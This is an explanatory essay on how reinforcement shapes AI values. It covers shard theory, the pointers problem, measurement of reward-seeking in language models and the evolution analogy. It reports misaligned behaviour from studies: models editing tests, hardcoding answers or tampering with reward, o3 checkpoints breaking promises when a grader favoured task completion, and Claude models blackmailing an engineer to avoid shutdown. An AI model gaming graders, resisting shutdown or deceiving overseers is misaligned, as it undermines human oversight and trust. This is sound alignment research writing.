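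For example, suppose 1 picture in 100 from this world shows a mass grave, usually in a news broadcast. The person looks at 20 pictures and gives the world 2 points if they notice a grave and 10 if they don't. They notice one with probability $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$, so the average score is $0.18 \times 2 + 0.82 \times 10 \approx 8.5$. A peaceful world scores 10, and so does a world where the killing continues but the government censors the news.

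An AI that fits these scores will value censorship at 1.5 points and an end to the killing at no more than that. If ending the killing has any visible downside, the AI will prefer censorship. With 200 pictures, the uncensored world would drop to about 3 points, but the censored world would still score as well as the peaceful one.

The AI could describe its possible actions instead and ask the person to rank those, but people can't foresee everything an action would lead to. Some actions may not fit into their world model, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern thinker's. An AI that relies on the person's model inherits its mistakes. If it uses a better model of its own, it has to know which parts of that model correspond to the person's concepts. Wentworth thought "tree" was a fairly easy case, because an observer can learn something about other trees by looking at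 one, and even an alien would probably notice the pattern. But he had no general account of the correspondence, and considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time.

### The reply from shard theory

If shard theory is right, nobody has to write the pointer, because reward strengthens computations that already use the learner's concepts. In CHAI's example of the friend who smiles, those computations are thoughts about a particular friend and what might cheer them up. The friendship shard is about the friend because those thoughts were, so nobody has to define which arrangements of matter count as a happy friend.

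The theory can also explain how someone cares about more than their own estimate of a friend's happiness. Their world model represents the friend's happiness separately from what they will later believe about it. The friendship shard would therefore bid against a drug that merely convinced them that the friend was fine, much as a juice shard bids against the wire in the brain. Byrnes makes a similar point about someone who loves the moon. They wouldn't make themselves believe that a paper circle taped to the ceiling was the moon, because they judge the plan with their present desires and world model.

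This protection is only as good as the world model. One commenter on Byrnes's argument gave the example of people who value harmony in their social group but avoid every conflict, including those the group needs to have before it can get along. If they can't distinguish harmony from the absence of arguments, none of their shards can use the distinction. They may even resist correction, because they would see an argument about it as reducing harmony.

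Turner thinks that a pointer can be imprecise and still be good enough. One student might care slightly more about grades than another and spend a little longer on exam tricks, but both value doing well at school. The usual worry is that a powerful planner would find the plans in which an imprecise concept differs most from the real thing. Turner replies that someone who loves their brother wouldn't search through a vast number of plans for the one that looks best for him, because they can foresee that this plan might look best only because they misunderstand what he wants. This foresight requires them to know that their concept is imperfect, and the people avoiding conflict don't know that about theirs. It also wouldn't help if designers built a system to search in that way.

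### Whose pointer is it?

So far, the reply explains how a person's values come to be about things in that person's own world model. Wentworth's imaginary agent already had such values, and he asked how an AI could serve them. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, noted in a 2021 follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem* that people take several related problems to be the main one. Shard theory is strongest in explaining how a learner can come to value unseen things at all, and does less to show that one learner's concept of a happy friend matches another's.

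In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes what would follow if an AI's concepts didn't match ours. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own concept of "humans", and would readily replace actual people with something that fit that concept and took fewer resources.

Reinforcement does connect the two learners. If people reward an AI for approaching diamonds, they strengthen whichever of its concepts were active at the time. But they have only checked that the AI's concepts agree with theirs in the cases they rewarded, so the concepts may still differ in other cases.

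### When the reward itself is a proxy

Training on a few levels where the coin was not at the end was enough to correct the coin agents, but this remedy works only if the reward depends on the intended goal. In the friendship example, the reward depends on a smile instead.

Byrnes thinks the brain adjusts its desires until they predict reward. A learner that does this might have one weight for "my friend is happy" and one for "my friend is smiling". After each occasion, every active weight changes by a fifth of the gap between the reward and the total of the active weights. At first, happiness and smiles always occur together and the reward is 1, so both weights rise from 0 towards 0.5, where their total equals the reward.

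Then the friend gives a plainly forced smile. The reward still arrives, and the smile weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Later the friend is happy on the phone. The learner sees no smile and gets no reward, so the happiness weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4. After ten occasions of each kind, the weights are about 0.95 for smiling and 0.05 for happiness, so the cases that separate the two have taught the learner to care about smiles. Under REINFORCE, a reward of 0 changes nothing, so the happiness weight wouldn't fall, but the smile weight would still grow.

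Byrnes discusses this kind of failure in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), which concerns a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does. Byrnes calls the process that updates the AI's desires *sculpting*, and treats it as separate from the process that updates its world model. *Over-sculpting* happens when sculpting continues for so long that the desires fit even the errors in the reward. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, a capable AI might learn to force people to approve. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, or scoring well through unintended solutions.

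One could stop the sculpting early, but then the AI's desires would depend on which ones happened to form first, perhaps even on the random numbers that started its training. Stopping early also doesn't guarantee that the intended desire forms first. Engineers often stop training a network early on the assumption that it learns the simple, true pattern before it learns the noise. Byrnes doubts that this applies to "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people". Both require modeling what the other person believes, but the second is more directly connected to something visible, the other person's annoyance. He therefore expects the worse concept to form first.

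### How compassion might stay on target

People seem to avoid the worst of this, since most don't learn to betray their absent friends whenever they could get away with it. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being who offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens. Nobody would ever find out, but he wouldn't press it.

He hypothesizes that inborn circuits detect other people from cues such as faces, voices and touch. While these cues are present, the brain updates a learned model of other people's feelings. Otherwise the updates pause, but the model still reacts when a person merely thinks about someone suffering. Its reaction triggers reward or penalty. In the smile example, a happy friend on the phone would then trigger reward without a visible smile, and the happiness weight wouldn't decay.

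Byrnes partly corrected this account in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). Pausing updates does not by itself make anyone kind, and is more likely to produce phobias, as when someone stays afraid of spiders after many harmless encounters with them. He now thinks it matters most that the reward responds to the right thing, in this case the belief that the aliens are happy.

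If Byrnes is right, reinforcement can bind people's values to the feelings of others partly because people's reward already depends on their beliefs about those feelings. Evolution would then have done some of the pointing before any shard formed, though how a genome could do this without access to learned concepts is disputed. The hypothesis is a sketch, and a commenter on the 2025 essay argued that it gives inborn compassion too much credit, since for most of history people lived beside slaves and saw them suffer daily, yet few objected. The commenter thinks culture and explicit reasoning produce much of modern moral concern, which people then come to feel. Either way, people's values seem less reliably bound to others' feelings than the example of friendship suggests.

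### Checking what an activation means

Designers might instead choose a concept and attach the desire to it themselves. In a plan Byrnes sketched in 2023, the AI first learns about the world until it has a concept of human flourishing. Engineers then find that concept inside the network, edit the part that scores thoughts as good or bad so that the concept gets a very high score, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. Byrnes called the plan mediocre and has since become more pessimistic about it.

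Byrnes can propose this because he expects such an AI to form separate but connected structures for beliefs and desires. The structure for desires is closer to a goal slot than anything in shard theory, though it would hold scores for many concepts instead of a single objective.

To find the concept, engineers might show the AI videos and record which units become active when somebody says "human flourishing". Those units might represent flourishing, a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video. Byrnes proposes studying when the units are active and what they connect to. One test would be to show the AI flourishing without the words, such as a village recovering from a famine, and the words without flourishing, such as a tyrant using them in a speech. Mini and colleagues did something similar when they moved the cheese around the maze.

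Anyone can see where the cheese is, however, whereas there is no such independent check for flourishing. Testers have to rely on their own judgement, so they can't test cases they disagree about or haven't imagined. The concept "I am being helpful" is harder still, because engineers would have to record the AI while it is being sincerely helpful, and its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it is sincere.

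### When the concept itself changes

Even a correct binding might fail later, because an AI that keeps learning will revise its concepts. Turner thinks people cope well with this. In *general alignment properties* (2022), he contrasts them with a variant of AIXI, the idealised reward-maximising agent, whose designers want it to value diamonds. The agent keeps its 50 best hypotheses about the world as computer programs, and a fixed procedure searches each program's memory for atoms arranged as diamond. If the agent comes to favour a physics that isn't based on atoms, the procedure finds no diamonds. Every plan then scores zero, so the agent stops pursuing diamonds.

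Physicists don't stop caring about their friends when they learn quantum mechanics, and children still care about animals after learning that animals are made of cells. Turner considers this a general property of people, whatever they value, and therefore worth explaining.

The examples are good evidence against hand-written pointers, but they are fairly weak tests of human ones. Quantum mechanics gives a deeper account of what friends are made of without changing which people are one's friends, so the physicist can keep using the old concept. Byrnes quotes a similar remark by Wei Dai, who doubted that losing faith in God is a severe crisis of this kind, because the concepts of oneself, other people and matter survive it.

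The problem is harder when a concept splits. Byrnes gives the example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which fits some of what people mean by helping and conflicts with the rest. A person would think it over, repeatedly consulting their social feelings, and arrive at a view. Byrnes doesn't know what an AI with a fixed desire to help would do. It might form a preference almost at random, avoid unfamiliar options altogether, or replace the old concept with new ones that it has no feelings about.

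Byrnes thinks an illusion hides this difficulty. When people ask whether some strange future counts as "human flourishing", they are largely asking whether it seems good to them, so the concept seems to give the right answers in new situations. An AI would have the concept without the human reactions behind it. The same commenter replied that Claude models already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from their training. Byrnes had already answered a version of this objection, arguing that internet text is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so such cases aren't truly new to a language model. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can easily test a model on a situation that no one has thought of.

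By 2026 Byrnes was describing the choice of whether to keep updating an AI's desires as a dilemma. If the updates continue, new technology will eventually create situations in which the reward differs from what its designers meant. If they stop, the AI's concepts will change until its old desires no longer mean what they did. He leans towards continuing, as people do, and continuing makes the quality of the reward matter even more.

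### From writing a pointer to choosing reinforcement

Reinforcement eases the pointers problem by removing the need for a written definition of juice or friendship. This helps, because the diamond-seeking AIXI shows how easily such definitions break. But reinforcement doesn't clearly dissolve the problem. People have solved only part of it, by means that nobody fully understands, and their solution may depend on an inborn reward system that an AI wouldn't have.

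Reinforcement is best described as moving the pointers problem. Designers no longer have to define what they want the AI to value, but they have to choose rewards that track it, supply cases that distinguish it from its proxies, and decide how long to continue the updates. Byrnes's two general plans in *My AGI safety research* (2025) both involve similar choices. In one, designers set the AI's desires directly, so they have to identify the right concept. In the other, they design its reward function, perhaps modeled on human social instincts.

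This is easier in one important way, because people can often judge a case even when they can't define the concept. A trainer can reward an AI for approaching a diamond rather than a sapphire without knowing any chemistry. For other targets, people are unsure how to judge the cases too. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes considers an AI that helps people achieve their goals. Those goals are partly unsettled, and a conversation can change them, so he finds it very hard to draw a principled line between advising someone and manipulating them. Trainers who can't tell advice from manipulation can't reward one and penalise the other.

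## Language models, which learn concepts before they are reinforced

Developers already train language models in the order that Byrnes suggested for giving an AI a desire. The system first learns a great deal about the world, and trainers then try to shape what it does with that knowledge. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. It then learns, still by prediction, to imitate example conversations in which an assistant answers well. Reinforcement comes last, when the model attempts a task, such as fixing a program, and a *grader* scores the result and supplies the reward. The grader may be a second network that predicts human approval or a set of tests that the program has to pass.

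A language model learns most of its concepts in pretraining. The training text covers stoves, friendship and honesty, and it includes textbooks on reinforcement learning, forum threads about programs that cheat on their tests, and novels about machines that pursue a score at any cost. So the model has concepts of "reward" and "grader" before it receives any reward.

This order breaks the simple story in which values develop alongside knowledge. The baby reached for juice long before it could think about its own reward circuitry. One argument against a goal slot was that a learner whose reward system works from the start never goes through a stage of understanding the world without wanting anything. A language model comes close to going through that stage. The order also undermines the reason for expecting a learner not to seek reward. In the example with two weights, the weight for expected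 reward never changed because its input was 0, but in a language model that input can be 1 from the first update.

Other parts of the theory still apply to language models. Reinforcement adjusts parameters throughout the network, many of which also hold its knowledge, and developers don't reserve a separate part for an objective. The claim that values depend on concepts fits language models even better than infants. It is also unclear whether a pretrained model wants anything. It has learned to predict people who want things, so it continues a devoted nurse's letter differently from a swindler's, and it may still have some of those people's tendencies when reinforcement begins.

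### The argument Turner withdrew

In 2022 Turner argued that reward-seeking could become a system's main aim only if it took hold early in reinforcement, when the system would not yet know about reward. He withdrew this argument in December 2025 because language models already understand what reward is when reinforcement starts. He said he had mostly been picturing a robot whose trainer presses a reward button, as in his diamond plan. By his own theory, reinforcement can strengthen thoughts about reward that a model is able to have because of pretraining.

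Turner gave two more reasons for thinking reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Pretraining text contains the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward, and a model that has learned to see itself as a clever AI may act out that stereotype. Giving models priorities has also proved easier than he expected, so he thinks a developer could get a model to prioritise reward simply by telling it to.

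He kept three claims: that reward is not by definition the aim of a system trained with reinforcement learning, that reward functions in realistic settings don't express goals, and that systems trained this way won't mainly optimize their reward signal. The third is a forecast, but the first two are conceptual, so experiments on language models have little bearing on them.

Many readers thought language models had already refuted the forecast, because models often cheat on programming tasks. Turner answered that the usual name for this, "reward hacking", has covered two behaviours since a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. One is *reward optimization*, which means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that computes it to always return the largest possible number. The other is *specification gaming*, for example hardcoding the answers to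 tests. Turner thinks nearly all the cheating people have observed is specification gaming.

Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model had no strong drive to tamper, but tampering is only one form of reward optimization. Turner accepts that a system might also choose ordinary actions because they maximize reward, and wrote that nobody knew how to test for this reliably.

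A model's written reasoning also doesn't settle whether the model values reward for its own sake. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" might value reward that way, but it might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating how AIs talk in stories, or seeking reward as a step towards some other goal.

One commenter on Turner's essay suspected that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task", in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, but only in certain kinds of coding work. In shard theory's terms, that would be a shard for task success. Another commenter questioned whether the line between specification gaming and reward optimization is natural, and gave the example of an AI that was supposed to speed up a function but instead overwrote the timer to return zero. Someone replied that the timer, like a camera, is an input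 to the reward function rather than part of it.

Turner still predicts that reinforcement won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer. He would count himself wrong if someone published a result in which a system met three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward more than 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks.
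- It came to do this through standard reinforcement, with no instruction to maximize reward and no training on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A second prediction is that such a system would merely be imitating stories about AI. To refute it, researchers would also need, for example, to get the same result from a model whose pretraining text never mentioned AI.

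### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a way to measure reward-seeking without relying on tampering or written reasoning (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). A model that serves the user and a model that serves the grader behave identically whenever the same behaviour satisfies both the user and the grader. To tell which kind a model is, researchers have to make it believe that satisfying the user and satisfying the grader require different behaviour.

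Stating the grader's preference in the prompt isn't enough, because the model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model and trained each copy on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents never show an AI acting on the preferences, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then do the same programming tasks.

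Each set of documents needs an opposing party. In early trials with only one party per set, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership came to believe that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it started using comprehensions.

The measure is the *grader gap*:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

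Here $f$ is a feature such as comprehensions and $\neg f$ is its opposite. The first term is how often the code has the feature when the copy writing it believes that the grader $G$ prefers the feature and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite. The second term is the rate in the copy with the reverse beliefs. If the rates were 80 and 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A negative gap would mean that $D$ had more influence. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both parties or follows both equally.

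A feature that already appears 95 percent of the time can rise by at most 5 points, so when the researchers average over many tasks, they subtract log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of percentages. The hypothetical rates of 80 and 30 percent differ by about 2.2 on that scale.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short tasks, the measurement identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version rather than to the method, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. This is plausible, but it leaves the method less well tested on loyalty to users, which matters a lot in practice.

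### How the gap grew

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, of o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement run that trained only for capabilities, not safety. Each checkpoint had 36 retrained copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairings of authorities and two directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap between the grader and each of the other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among users, leadership and a fictional EU law stayed flat or changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to every authority.

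The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about keeping promises, but mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also considers whether the growth occurs only because later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or because they reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. The researchers concluded that no such explanation accounts for the growth.

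The researchers also tested honesty, which matters more than quotation marks or loops. In one scenario the model can finish a coding task only with a restricted file-editing tool, and to get the necessary access it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed the two roles. Copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise 40 percent of the time when they believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 24 percent when they believed it rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 points. For the late checkpoint the figures were 87 and 9 percent, a gap of 78 points.

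The 9 percent result is as informative as the 87 percent result. In that condition the leadership supposedly wanted the task done, so the model kept its promise against the leadership's wishes and in line with the grader's. An ordinary honesty test would have given this copy a good score. The gap was also small early and large late in a second scenario, where the model suffers bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

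The researchers also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat by rewarding them on programming tasks whenever the tests passed. Both had learned to edit the test files. In gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15, which matches Redwood's impression that Kimi had internalised the training less. The synthetic documents never mention editing tests, so training in one kind of cheating had apparently strengthened a more general tendency to do what the grader favours, including when choosing between loops and comprehensions.

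This result fits the argument that a concept active across many tasks receives credit from all of them. Shard theory can accommodate it by positing a shard for satisfying graders, which uses a learned concept and is stronger in some contexts than others. But the result contradicts the 2022 expectation that the learner would not normally think about reward.

### What the grader gap leaves undecided

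Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by its effect on behaviour, so their measure doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives that can look alike in training. One AI might want high reward for the whole task, and another only for its present action. These two behave identically when a single reward arrives at the end. A third might want to be the version developers release, and might accept a lower reward to be chosen. All three could have a large grader gap during training, but the third would be harder to notice later.

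An *honest test* might distinguish some of these motives. Developers would truthfully offer the AI full control of its training process inside an isolated computer and see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about present reward should accept, while one that cares about being released has a reason to decline. But the AI may not believe the offer. If developers then trained it against accepting, it might learn to trust such offers even less.

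These results don't meet Turner's criterion. The o3 run comes close to satisfying the second condition, since the tendency grew during ordinary reinforcement. The 87 percent figure is above his threshold of 70 percent, but a model that breaks its promise finishes the task, so the figure doesn't measure a choice between the task and the reward. The style tests don't pose that choice either. The closest case is a transcript in which a user asked for an odd number, stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint answered 4. This is a single transcript that the researchers picked as an illustration. The experiment didn't test the third condition, because matching a grader's preferred quotation marks doesn't alter the reward signal. Still, a model that keeps promises only when it expects a grader to approve is a problem even if it would never tamper with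 that signal.

The full paper also cites evidence from inside a model. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 represents environments that are easy to exploit differently from those that are hard to exploit, and that this difference grew over training. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. By the report's definitions, this is closer to evidence of caring than mere knowledge that graders exist would be, though it doesn't show that the model cares about the grader for its own sake.

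Evidence of this kind is becoming more important. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts but reasoned about graders in only 30 to 32 percent. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

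The trend also comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short, simple programming tasks. On some harder tasks, the copies often failed to recall what they had learned from the documents, so a small gap there may reflect poor recall rather than loyalty to the user.

### Values that come from text

If pretraining gives a model the concept of a grader, it also gives it concepts that people would prefer it to act on. Carlsmith argues that a model must understand what words like "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean at a very early stage. A model can understand these concepts without being moved by them, but he thinks understanding them makes it more likely that they will end up structuring its motives. He adds that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over to new situations reasonably well, and that when current models misbehave, they mostly pursue goals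 people can recognise, such as finishing the task. He still finds it plausible that fully understanding these systems would reveal quite alien motives.

The argument is sound, but it applies equally to "honesty" and to "what a grader will accept as honesty". A model has both concepts when reinforcement starts, and they agree in nearly every case that a competent grader scores. This creates the same risk as always placing the coin at the end of the level, and the late o3 checkpoint seems to have learned to pursue mostly what a grader will accept.

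Some researchers want to avoid this by teaching values during pretraining. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) call present alignment practice superficial because it comes after the model has formed most of its patterns of reasoning. They propose rewriting the training text as the experience of a single "I". The text of *Moby Dick* would begin with this "I" remarking that it is reading the book today. Facts about forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also teaches care for the land. Simple definitions of honesty would come early, and hard dilemmas later. The researchers hope this would make knowledge and values much harder to separate.

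The proposal would restore some of the overlap between learning about the world and forming values, as happens in a child's development, but through prediction instead of reward. Aydin and colleagues offer arguments for it but no experiments. A model that learns to predict an honest narrator has learned what honest narrators do, but it may not care enough about honesty to act the same way when honesty puts it at a disadvantage.

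Smaller experiments suggest that text can make some difference. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the behaviour came mainly from pretraining. Safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar scenario the model fell back on how its pretraining text had led it to expect an AI to behave in a dramatic story. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

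The researchers then changed those expectations. They trained models on invented documents about Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about AIs that act well, though not stories about blackmail. After some general training on chat transcripts, the rate of blackmail was 19 percent, compared with 65 percent without the documents. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement.

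The model learned from both the documents and the transcripts by prediction, with no reward at those stages. By Pope and Turner's definitions, the new tendency is a value, because it influences decisions in certain contexts, but it isn't a shard, because reinforcement events didn't build it. A defender of the theory could count every correction in pretraining as a reinforcement event, since each one strengthens whatever produced a good prediction. But then learning that "stove" follows "kettle" would be the same kind of process as acquiring a value, and the theory would no longer distinguish between its two kinds of learning.

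A milder reading is that the stories changed only what the model knows. Someone who already wants to be a good doctor will act differently after learning what good doctors do. In the same way, chat training may give a model a tendency to act as the assistant would, and the stories may then change its picture of the assistant. Kutasov and colleagues found a sign that this picture can differ from the model's own outlook. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The researchers say they don't fully understand why their documents work.

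### How far alignment training carries over

If values are bound to contexts, training in one setting may do little in another, as the most obvious remedy for blackmail illustrates. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining temptations much like those in three tests of misbehaviour. The average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much of this data.

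Training on these near-copies of the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

A smaller and less similar set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, worked better. The AI itself is never tempted in these examples. About 3 million words and word fragments of this material reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much as 85 million of the other kind, and the resulting model did best on the broader audit. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

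Shard theory can explain both outcomes. Examples of refusing one kind of temptation might strengthen an influence that only that kind of situation activates, while advice that gives reasons might strengthen concepts that many situations share. But the theory didn't predict which dataset would have which effect, and any account in which networks learn narrow patterns from narrow data would explain the failure equally well.

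By December 2026 the general picture was less encouraging than these successes. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both assessments can be true because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the best methods they had found, on a limited set of tests. They also don't believe these methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to cheat in environments that encourage it. Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b came to follow the grader so closely through that kind of learning.

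## Evolution and inclusive fitness as a disputed example

People who expected a language model's training to fail in new situations were citing an example from biology long before researchers could measure how far such training carries over. Natural selection favours *inclusive fitness*, which is success in passing on one's genes, including through effects on relatives. People understand inclusive fitness well enough to write equations about it, yet many of them use contraception.

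One of those equations comes from the biologist W. D. Hamilton. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology*, a tendency to help relatives evolves when

$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is what helping costs the helper in offspring, $b$ is what the relative gains, and $r$ is how closely the two are related. For full sisters, $r$ is one half. Selection therefore favours a woman giving up one child of her own if this lets her sister raise three more, because half of three is more than one.

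Hardly anyone values their sister according to how much she adds to their inclusive fitness. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined people who consciously pursued inclusive fitness. Women past childbearing age would look after grandchildren until illness made them a net burden, and would then end their lives. Yudkowsky used the example of evolution again in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, to argue that training hard on an exact target doesn't make a system pursue that target in new circumstances. Evolution is also the main analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

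Soares explained the argument in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Clearer Thinking*. An observer of early humans would have seen them eating fairly healthily and raising children, with the cleverer ones raising more. The observer could have supposed that humans wanted descendants, or that they wanted sweet food, sex and other things that usually led to descendants. Both theories fit everything the observer saw. The evidence could distinguish the theories only once people could make Oreos and birth control. If people wanted to pass on their genes, Soares said, they would compete for places in sperm and egg banks as hard as they compete for places in higher education.

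Soares thinks a chatbot's helpfulness during training is ambiguous in the same way, so he looks at cases where it fails. Some chatbots have encouraged users' psychotic beliefs, yet when asked what to do for a person with such symptoms, they correctly answer that the person should get some sleep.

Contraception matters to Soares because people who use it know that it prevents pregnancy. In his 2022 account, early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, since they couldn't yet reason about fitness. Their descendants learned to reason about fitness, but understanding it didn't lead them to eat or have sex for its sake.

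### Pope's objection

Pope rejected the comparison in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), arguing that evolution acted on people's values only indirectly. It selected genes, the genes built a learning process and some reward circuits, and each person's values then grew out of that person's experience. If we already know someone's learning process, reward circuits and surroundings, we learn nothing more about their values from knowing how evolution produced the learning process and circuits.

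Pope also argued that evolution could not have made humans value inclusive fitness. No early human had the concept, so reinforcement had no thought of fitness to strengthen. Likewise, the baby's weight for expected reward stayed at zero because its input was never active. Turner, whom Pope quotes, added that evolution could have instilled the value only if some mutation had made people more likely to think about fitness around the time they got a reward. It wouldn't help if their descendants had such thoughts thousands of years later.

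A result from population genetics makes the argument more exact. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Alan Robertson and George Price independently showed how much selection changes the average of a trait $z$ in one generation. In the simple case where children inherit the trait exactly,

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{cov}(w, z),$$

where $w$ is relative fitness, scaled so that its average is 1. Suppose half of a population likes ripe fruit ($z=1$) and leaves 10 percent more offspring than average, while the other half doesn't ($z=0$) and leaves 10 percent fewer. The covariance is $0.5 \times 1.1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.05$, so the fruit-lovers go from 50 to 55 percent of the population.

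Now let $z$ be how strongly a person values inclusive fitness as such. If nobody has the concept, $z$ is 0 for everyone, the covariance is 0, and selection does not change $z$ however long it continues. Some gene might have made its carriers value fitness if they ever learned of the concept, but it would have given them no advantage until they did.

The remaining possibility was for the genome to build in a model of DNA and of everything that affects fitness. Pope quotes *Risks from Learned Optimization* on why this would require such a long description. A concept of food or pain can be described briefly because the senses supply most of the information, but nothing that early humans saw or heard would have let them infer that DNA existed.

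*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope's second essay on the subject, concerns Soares's name for the possibility that an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains while its good behaviour fails to follow. Pope explains the sudden growth of human ability by culture. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years, while selection acts once. Before culture, an animal's learning was lost when it died. If people passed on even a ten-thousandth of theirs, culture would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genes changed. Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable wasted learning to recover, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large model.

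In the same essay, Pope denies that contraception is a case of a trained system meeting a new situation. Pope argues that people today learn from birth in modern surroundings, not on the savanna, so each person is a new training run of roughly the same learner on different data from their ancestors'. Someone who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it, much as the baby came to value juice.

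According to Pope, to repeat evolution's failure a developer would have to build an inner learner whose training signal doesn't include the developer's goal, give it about a billion times as many updates as the outer process, and never intervene. Evolution can't intervene when someone picks up a habit that will leave them with fewer descendants, but a developer can stop a training run.

### Selection, lifetimes and training

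| | Natural selection | A human lifetime | Training a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each gene is in a population | Connections in one brain | Weights in one network |
| How often a signal arrives | About once a generation | Many times a minute or more | After each batch of text or attempts |
| What the signal can depend on | Surviving offspring, including those of relatives | What inborn circuits detect, and errors of prediction | Anything the developers can score |
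| Whether the concept of the target exists when values form | No | Yes for juice and friends, usually not for the reward circuits | Usually yes in a language model, often no in a game-playing agent |

Training a network is clearly closer to learning within a lifetime than to evolution, both in what changes and in how often it changes. Pope adds that the genome has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or even a current network, and the number of parts seems to matter a great deal for how a system learns.

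The third row is less favourable to him. Selection's signal was fitness itself, because fitness is leaving more copies of a gene, whereas developers who reward honesty have to rely on a grader's opinion of what is honest. Developers can score many more things than selection could, including a model's reasoning, and they can inspect the results, but they can also reward the wrong thing. Yudkowsky uses this contrast in his argument, since even an exact and very simple target did not end up in the minds it shaped.

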